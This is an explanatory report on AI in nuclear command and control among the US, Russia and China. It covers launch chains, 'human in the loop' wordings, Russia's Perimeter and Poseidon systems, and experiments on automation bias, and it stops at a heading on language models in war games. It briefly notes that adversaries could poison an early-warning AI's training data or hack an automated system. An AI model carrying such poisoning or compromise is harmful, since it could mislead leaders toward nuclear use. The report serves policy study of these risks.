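# A US–Russia–China pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and the problem of verifying it

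## How a nuclear launch is decided, and where AI could enter

The United States, Russia and China hold the world's three largest nuclear arsenals. Each government has said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed this together in November 2024. The three have never made that commitment jointly. As of early December 2026, they have no shared definition of human control and no way to check whether the others practise it.

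Campaigners, scientists and some governments want more than this. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls on the major nuclear-armed states to promise formally, preferably in a binding agreement, that people will keep effective control of every nuclear launch decision. How much such a commitment would cover depends on how a launch order comes about, because artificial intelligence (AI) could enter at several points both before and after the order is given.

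Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The American version comprises perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The United States is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising the network to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The term itself causes confusion between countries. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that in China it refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while Americans use it for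 the entire infrastructure.

### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may consult military leaders but doesn't need their approval or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must obey legal orders from a competent authority. If they doubted that a launch order was legal, this would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

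Russia's nuclear doctrine, last revised in November 2024, reserves the decision for the president. According to outside accounts, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help pass on the order, but it is unclear whether either could block it. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's supreme military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. Beijing has published little else about the procedure. The American chain of command is by far the best documented of the three, and the other two may differ from it in detail.

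### The chain, step by step

The process begins with sensors. American infrared satellites in high orbits watch for missile launches around the world, and ground radars track the missiles in flight. AI could classify what these sensors detect, distinguishing a missile from a harmless heat source, or one type of missile from another. Su and colleagues write that faster processing might give leaders more time to respond, but that the system could also report an attack that does not exist (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative).

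The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way. The United States uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be enough to produce a false alarm. Its military calls this dual phenomenology. AI could combine these readings with intelligence reports to estimate how likely it is that an attack has begun. But the protection depends on the two sources being independent, and a single model interpreting both would give them a common point of failure.

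If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who describe the possible attack and explain the options. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. If there is time, the president could ask Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, to draw up an alternative. Decision-support software, which sorts data, estimates what is happening or suggests options but leaves the choice to a person, would be used at this stage. It might rank the prepared plans, forecast an enemy's reply or draft a new plan faster than a staff could. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure would choose from machine-generated options that omit more creative ways out of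 the crisis. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better judgement, makes that worry more credible.

The president then decides, and confirms their identity to officers at the Pentagon using codes on a card they carry, known as the "biscuit". This check confirms who gave the order but does not assess whether it is wise. Ordinary software can compare the codes without AI, but a state might still add AI to message authentication. Congress addressed a similar possibility in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities".

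The order then goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and from there to bombers, submarines and missile silos. Hardened satellites carry messages, a converted Boeing 747 can serve as a flying command post, and the E-6B aircraft relays orders to submerged submarines. AI could route traffic around damaged links or look for intruders on the network. This software would not make the launch decision, but a fault in it could delay a genuine order or, far worse, let a false one through.

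The last stage is the launch and flight. Crews carry out the order, and from then on a ballistic missile follows its own guidance computer, and no one can steer it or call it back. Machines have therefore long controlled the final stage, and few people object, because a human chose the target beforehand. AI could give machines considerably more control at this stage. It might steer a cruise missile or an underwater vehicle around defences for hours, or pick among targets on the way. The more it did so, the less the original human authorisation would determine what the weapon did.

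A state could also remove the human decision from the chain by linking the assessment of an attack directly to the transmission of a launch order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for use if its leaders had already been killed, and people still disagree about how close it comes to working this way.

### The minutes available

A government would want a machine in this chain mainly to save time. Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire before the attack destroys American weapons or the command system, detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch must all happen within that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning,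 weigh the options and choose.

Launch under attack means firing after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. Many writers call this launch on warning. Su and colleagues note that people often conflate the two terms, and that American officials tend to prefer "under attack" because several independent sensors would have confirmed the warning. Su and colleagues consider that label misleading, since the retaliatory missiles would leave before any incoming warhead had exploded.

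China may be moving towards the same posture, according to the Pentagon. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, cite the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. If the missile's flight lasted half an hour, about 26 minutes would remain. These are US estimates of a rival's capabilities, and Beijing still affirms its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel in China's missile force, said in 2020 that the country could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

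The short deadline applies to only one kind of war, and even then a president may let it pass. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and missile submarines at sea would probably survive a strike on American soil, so the president could wait for the facts and still retaliate. Critics of keeping the option to launch promptly point out that the United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and argue that without this option a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. AI that saves four minutes would be valuable to a state that intends to fire first, but of little use to one willing to absorb a first strike.

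### How much AI these systems contain today

Nobody outside the governments knows precisely how much AI is already used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning already contributes to many NC3 systems, but they report an assumption that its main role is support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) likewise judge that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's use of AI, though efforts continue on NC3 cybersecurity. Kimball, by contrast, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control.

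The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance, since both accept that AI is entering the network. But the public has little besides an assumption and official assurances to support the claim that AI has stayed out of the dangerous parts. General Anthony Cotton, when he led Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Accelerating a decision means using AI in the warning and advice stages, well before a launch.

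### Fixed rules and learned models

Nuclear systems used automation long before modern AI, and the older kind poses different problems. Engineers write out the conditions of a fixed automatic rule in full. For example, a rule might sound the alarm if a satellite reports a launch and a radar reports an object on a matching track. An auditor with access to the code can read the rule and work out what the system will do. Such a rule can still fail badly, as in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles.

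Engineers build a learned model differently, by feeding a program many examples and letting a training procedure adjust its internal numbers until the outputs fit. No one writes down the resulting rule, and in a large model no one can fully state it, which is why people call such models black boxes. Training also needs examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises. Su and colleagues argue that this shortage pushes developers towards large language models, which train on enormous amounts of text, and they report doubts about whether such models can give sound advice under extreme pressure. They add that an adversary could deliberately corrupt the training data, and that the model's opacity would help hide the damage.

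If "AI" means learned models, a pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions would still permit a crude automatic trigger that checks three conditions and involves no learning. A pledge that humans will make the decision would prohibit leaving it to either a learned model or an automatic trigger.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Most official statements rely on the metaphor of a "loop", which engineers and soldiers use to describe a person's place in an automated process. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces one standard definition to the US Department of Defense, which adopted it in 2012 for weapons in general.

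A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person authorises the action. The American nuclear procedure is an example, because no missile launches unless the president orders it and crews carry out the order.

A human is "on the loop" when a system acts by itself unless a person stops it. For example, software could confirm an attack, start a five-minute countdown and then send the launch order to the silos unless a duty officer cancels it. No nuclear-armed state has acknowledged building such a system.

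When the human is out of the loop, no one can intervene. An example would be a retaliatory system with no crew on duty that fired as soon as its sensors detected nuclear explosions.

The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer freezes, faints or cannot make sense of the screen, a launch cannot go ahead under the first arrangement but can under the second. A government that promises "human control" without saying which arrangement it means therefore leaves open whether a launch could happen without anyone approving it, and Su and colleagues find that states understand the phrase differently. "In the loop" is also imprecise, because it can suggest that someone supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice.

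The phrase "human in the loop" also leaves unclear which loop is meant. In 2022 the United States, under Joe Biden, committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. On its face, that includes the warning and advice that come before a decision. In 2024 Biden and Xi spoke only of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A narrower promise like this is a launch-only pledge, which covers the decision but not what leads up to it.

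### Pledges, statements and treaties

The loosest commitment a government can make is a declaratory pledge, a public statement of policy with no treaty, inspection or penalty behind it. A government can drop such a pledge as easily as it made it. All three states have made one. In a May 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration repeated that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. In a November 2025 white paper, China called it essential that human beings "take the ultimate responsibility".

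In a joint political statement, such as the affirmation by Biden and Xi, two or more governments agree on common wording. The statement creates no legal duty, but a government that breaks it embarrasses itself before a named partner. A treaty is legally binding. Its parties normally ratify it under their own laws, and it usually sets definitions, a duration and terms for withdrawal.

Any of these commitments could include verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping its word. In practice, elaborate verification has come with treaties. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, provided for data exchanges, notifications, inspections at bases, and a standing commission where either side could raise complaints. Each side also used its national technical means, chiefly its own satellites, to count silos, submarines and bombers. These measures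 worked because the treaty limited objects that inspectors could see and count.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Their figures for the three largest arsenals are approximate:

| | Military stockpile | Deployed part of the stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
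| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 620 | 34 | none | 620 |

The Chinese figure for deployed warheads is especially uncertain because it is based partly on private remarks by American officials. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian, and these are mainly the ones that could be launched within minutes of a warning. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. But it has been building silos and launchers quickly, and now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

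No treaty limits any of these forces. New START had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep observing the central limits for a year. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said afterwards that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

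The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* shows that the offer did not include verification, so any remaining restraint rests on declarations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, warns that losing shared information and a regular channel for dialogue encourages each side to plan for the worst.

The three governments also disagree about what should come next. American officials want an agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones New START left out, and addresses China's build-up. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied in February that Beijing would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first. When Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's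 *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls that "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that no arms control negotiations are under way in any format. A day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, as the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Рябков* (2026).

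## Perimeter and Poseidon: Russian systems that test the definition

A promise of human control would be hard to apply to two Russian nuclear systems. Perimeter, on duty since 1985, can pass a launch order to Russia's missiles even after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Poseidon, still in testing, is an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would travel for days to reach its target. Both have been called "doomsday" systems, and some claims about both go beyond the evidence.

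### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners feared a decapitation strike, one that would kill the leadership and cut its links to the missile forces before anyone could order retaliation. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a secret speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). Engineers designed Perimeter so that retaliation would follow even if a decapitation strike succeeded.

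*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026), a post on a website about Russia's nuclear forces, gives the most careful recent account. When the early-warning system detects a missile attack, the leadership can issue a "preliminary command", which allows the network to transmit a launch order later but does not launch anything itself. Reserve command posts then wait for that order. If none comes, they can issue one themselves, provided they have lost contact with the leadership and have positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on home territory.

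Bruce Blair, the American researcher who first made the system public, added details from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Blair (1993) writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the activating message contains part of the missile unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise withholds from lower ranks. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe the explosion sensors as a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure detectors.

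The duty crew is three officers in a deep bunker, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). If the conditions hold, the officers launch command rockets, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads. These rockets fly for about half an hour and broadcast the launch order to the missile fields below. Silo-based missiles that survived the attack then launch without any action by their own crews. Podvig writes that later versions can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

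On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a rehearsal that at first looked like an ordinary missile test. In Blair's reconstruction, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. That rocket relayed the order in flight to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

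### Why accounts of the crew differ

Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". RAND, the American research institute, calls Dead Hand an automated system that permits a launch without real-time commands from national leadership. Readers could easily conclude from either description that no person decides whether to launch.

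Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had been assigned to perfect the troubled and "partially automatic" system (West Hawaii Today, 2012). Yarynich later clarified that people in the protected command post made the final decision, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, an article by the exiled Russian opposition figure Khodorkovsky (2026). The two versions are compatible, since the machines would pass on the order and fire the missiles only after officers had given it. RAND's description also remains accurate with a crew in the bunker, because those officers are not the national leadership.

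Soviet officials did consider taking the decision away from the crew. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and informed the adversary. Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that nobody had adopted the proposal by then. Podvig knows of no document showing that the Soviet Perimeter ever ran in automatic mode.

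How Perimeter works today is less clear. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped to develop the system and returned to work on it in the mid-2000s, has written in a veterans' newspaper that it can now operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, a person still makes the final decision. Once the leadership has switched on the automatic mode, the system can retaliate without any further human decision if the programmed conditions are met. Khalin has first-hand knowledge, but he describes only what the equipment can do. Whether Russia plans to use the automatic mode, and in what circumstances, is unknown.

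Other Russian statements are vaguer, which may be useful to Moscow. Mikhail Khodarenok, a colonel and military commentator, told the state news site Vesti (2026) that Perimeter would launch Russia's strategic forces if an enemy had struck and contact with the leadership was lost. He was warning that no attacker could escape retaliation, and mentioning three officers who might hesitate would have weakened the warning.

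Podvig doubts that the two modes differ much in this bunker, since an operator who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does only what a wire could do. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig had raised the same doubt about keeping a human in the loop. But Podvig also recounts an incident, described by Yarynich, in which the Soviet missile forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division carried out the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error.

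Those commanders could compare the message with a world that was otherwise calm. Officers in Perimeter's bunker would have lost contact with Moscow and would have little to check except sensor readings of nuclear explosions. They could still wait or try another radio channel. A person in that position is a weaker safeguard than the phrase "human control" suggests, but this evidence doesn't show that the safeguard is worthless.

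### The bunker in the Urals

The system returned to the news in September 2026, when the Danish outlet Danwatch published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). Working with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, Danwatch drew on a collection of more than two million Russian procurement documents. It found that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military had bought materials for "Object 1335", a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals, including enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable.

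Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated". A poster found by the Dossier Center outlines the bunker's history from the start of construction in 1982, and it convinced Podvig that the bunker never shut down. Object 1335 is also just one of many reserve command posts, some of them airborne. The procurement records don't show a change in who makes the decision, because a bunker needs steel and cable whether or not it has a crew.

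Experts also disagree about Russia's motive. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis told Danwatch that Moscow was worried about growing American capabilities. A Norwegian intelligence lecturer pointed to America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig sees no sign of paranoia, because any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

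### The case for automation

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another veteran of the programme, say that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who doubts that retaliation will survive an attack has a reason to fire on the first ambiguous warning. With Perimeter in place, that leader could wait. Though people who build such a machine have an interest in making it sound prudent, their account does explain how Perimeter could be useful even while Moscow kept it secret. A doomsday machine cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it, as Dr. Strangelove complains in Stanley Kubrick's film, but it could still reassure its owners.

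In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build a dead hand of its own. According to *Delegating Destruction*, they argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond, so a first strike might cripple the American command network before the president could retaliate, or push the president into a bad decision. In their view, automation would discourage a first strike by making retaliation more certain. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) notes that they have since repeated their call.

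The Bulletin reported that Tom Nichols, then a professor at the US Naval War College, harshly criticized the proposal, citing accidental launch as a main objection. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including relative optimists about military AI, see substantial risk in removing humans from the decision. Hackers might trigger or disable the system. Automation has also failed badly in other fields. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and in the 2010 "flash crash" automated trading temporarily wiped out around a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes.

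Perimeter's reserve posts wait for confirmation of an attack, such as actual explosions, which protects against a false radar warning. A further objection is that a system meant to beat a shrinking deadline might have to act before anything had exploded, and would lose that protection. Even Perimeter's rule isn't foolproof, and RAND treats a false indication of attack within Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war.

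The United States also has less need for such a system because it keeps missile submarines at sea. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and America does not. The claim about Russia is contestable because Russia has submarines too, along with mobile missiles. But fear of a decapitation strike can make automation attractive even to people who have never built such a system. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, in which players faced a possible collapse of their command system. In many games, some players wanted to hand the launch decision entirely to algorithms. The games were short and stressful, and players seldom explained how such a system would work.

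### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might also want automation for attack. Schwartz and Horowitz start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gains an advantage, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash. Using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state would invite destruction, so the target of a threat may expect a human leader to back down. Handing the launch decision to a computer could make the threat more credible, because the leader would no longer be able to back down.

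To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the story, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops. In one version, Putin makes the launch decision himself. In the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The table shows the effect of the automated version compared with the human one.

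| Sample | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed NATO action, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly higher, not statistically significant | Higher |
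| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% in both versions | Higher: support for NATO action about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

For the second experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the first experiment's explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. In the third, each politician read both versions in random order, which provides more information from a small sample but makes the comparison obvious to them.

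Depending on the version, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants in the first experiment still supported NATO action despite the automated threat. Participants who read that threat were no keener on military spending or on keeping British nuclear weapons than those who read the ordinary one, so automation did not have the expected drawbacks for Russia.

The politicians' answers are harder to interpret. The politicians became more willing to yield, although they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine threat would give them a better excuse for retreating. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

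The automated version also adds a public announcement by Putin, and its trigger includes merely deploying strike aircraft. These additions could explain some of the effect, and removing the sentence about the computer would not have corrected for them.

Surveys like these can show how the way a threat is described changes what people say they would support. A review of 162 paired experiments, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, found that elites generally respond to such changes much as the public does. But members of Parliament may answer a questionnaire differently from how a cabinet would decide with missiles in the air, and few members are nuclear experts. The surveys also measured only how the targets of a threat respond, not whether Putin or any other leader would give up personal control of a nuclear arsenal to gain nine points of leverage.

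In both versions, participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, it had also confirmed that the system was on. Real governments would probably have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat, but argue that the threat might still work if the target thought the claim could be true. This favours the state making the threat, because even a five per cent chance that its system is on may frighten a rival.

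### Poseidon

Putin announced Poseidon in 2018 as an unmanned vehicle with a nuclear engine and warhead, able to cross an ocean and strike the American coast. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) calls it a second-strike weapon, meant for use after the opening exchange of a nuclear war. The vehicle is reportedly about 24 metres long, with a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres.

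According to Putin, Russia launched a Poseidon from a submarine on 28 October 2025 and for the first time started its reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time" (The Barents Observer, *Russia claims successful test of Poseidon nuclear-powered underwater drone*). The Associated Press (2025) reported that Putin did not say where the test took place. Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025) described the event more cautiously, as a successful separation trial of a weapon still in development.

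Russian military blogs reported that the Khabarovsk, the first of three submarines intended to carry Poseidon routinely, put to sea for trials on 17 August 2026. It can reportedly hold six of the vehicles. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site relaying the newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that testing was still under way in late October 2026 and that Russian experts expected the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

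Nilsen calls the weapon autonomous, and Russia's defence ministry speaks of "robotic systems", but neither explains how it navigates. At a minimum, an uncrewed vehicle must hold its course and depth and keep its reactor running. It may also avoid obstacles and pursuers. It is not publicly known whether it can choose another target or abandon its mission. "Autonomous" could therefore describe an autopilot not much more sophisticated than a torpedo's, or a system closer to a robot that makes tactical choices.

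Even a simple autopilot would control the weapon for days. Ifeng reports that Poseidon's top speed is believed to be 60 to 70 knots, at which it would take between three and four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. At a quieter speed it would take longer. Sea water blocks most radio signals, so sending it new orders at great depth would be difficult, and like a ballistic missile it may be impossible to recall. But a war is far more likely to end, or a government to change its mind, over several days than in the half hour a ballistic missile takes to reach its target.

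The Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told *Izvestia* that Poseidon could also wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it receives a signal. Releasing the vehicle and sending it to attack would then be separate acts, perhaps months apart, and a human could order both. There is no evidence that Russia plans to connect the starting signal to an automatic Perimeter, but if it did, a machine could begin an attack with a weapon that a human had released earlier.

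### Applying the two wordings

If officers make the launch decision, Perimeter satisfies both "human control over the decision" and "human in the loop", because no missile launches until they act, even though the missiles then fire without crews. But neither phrase specifies which human must decide. A state could keep its promise even if its president were dead and a few officers had ordered the destruction of another country. Blair wrote that American commanders also had authority to retaliate under similar conditions from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

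In automatic mode, Perimeter fails the "in the loop" test. Surviving leaders who could still switch it off would be "on the loop", but once they were dead nobody would be. The wording that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024, "human control over the decision", leaves more room for interpretation. Under it, Moscow could argue that the leaders made the decision when they turned the system on and approved its conditions, and that the machine only carried it out later.

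Poseidon passes both tests if a person orders its release, or orders it to start from a waiting position. Requiring a person to be "in the loop" for everything the weapon does afterwards would rule out ballistic missiles too. A pledge could instead require a person to choose the target before release and forbid the vehicle to select another. To exclude an automatic Perimeter, the pledge would have to require a new human order after an attack on Russia had begun, rather than a standing instruction given beforehand.

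## AI in warning and advice: what a launch-only pledge leaves out

Even if a pledge required a new human order for every launch, the person giving that order would depend on what the command system reported. A president with ten minutes to decide cannot inspect the radar data or draft a war plan. A launch-only pledge would permit the president to choose freely among three options that AI had selected, in response to a threat that AI had misclassified.

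Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, sees the main danger in AI used for warning and advice. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries less about machines with authority over nuclear weapons than about machines that speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, likewise calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "clearly insufficient".

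### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and a screen indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. Within minutes the system reported four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess the report and pass his judgement to commanders who would advise the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

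The warning came during a tense month. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack.

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. In later interviews he explained that an American first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although missiles from America would have needed several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. He recalled thinking the odds were about even, and he knew he was right only when nothing landed. Investigators later found that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

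Petrov's most useful knowledge was his idea of how a nuclear war would start, which was not in the satellite data. The alarm did not fit that idea. Software that only forwarded the alarm would have sent Moscow a report that five missiles were on their way. The Soviet Union would still have honoured a launch-only pledge, because Andropov would have made the final decision, but he would have based it on a false report.

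The case is weaker evidence for human judgement in general. Petrov's superiors could have waited for the radars, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack. His reasoning about numbers would also have misled him if the Americans had opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, which was the attack Soviet planners feared. Finally, one case cannot show how often officers in his position would doubt a warning, and Petrov was unusual. He had trained as an engineer, and he believed that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on.

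### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can estimate how often people follow a machine that is wrong, at least in simpler tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew most came closest to trusting it the right amount.

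*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They completed five practice rounds, then ten real ones with seven or ten seconds for each. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants were told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and others that it was still in training.

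In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, members of the public followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are percentages of all trials with an algorithm, including those in which it was right. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. The cadets, who are future officers, therefore accepted about one in twelve errors they could have caught. Training may well explain why they did better than the public, though the experiment cannot prove it.

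The same experiment provides some evidence of the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right. It counts anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, and the number of trials behind it matches the total number of easy rounds with an algorithm.

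The cadets treated human and machine advisers almost alike, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent). This is sensible for identifying aircraft, but in a nuclear command post every system would arrive with assurances of extensive testing, and no one can test a system against a real nuclear attack. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one of varying accuracy, which means that people are more likely to stop checking a warning system after it has worked for twenty years.

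The experiment's participants looked at aircraft on a screen for course credit, a very different task from advising a president. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Real accidents have involved both too much and too little trust in automation. Horowitz and Kahn describe two in 2003, when failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles, and a habit of relying on the automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

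### Language models in war games

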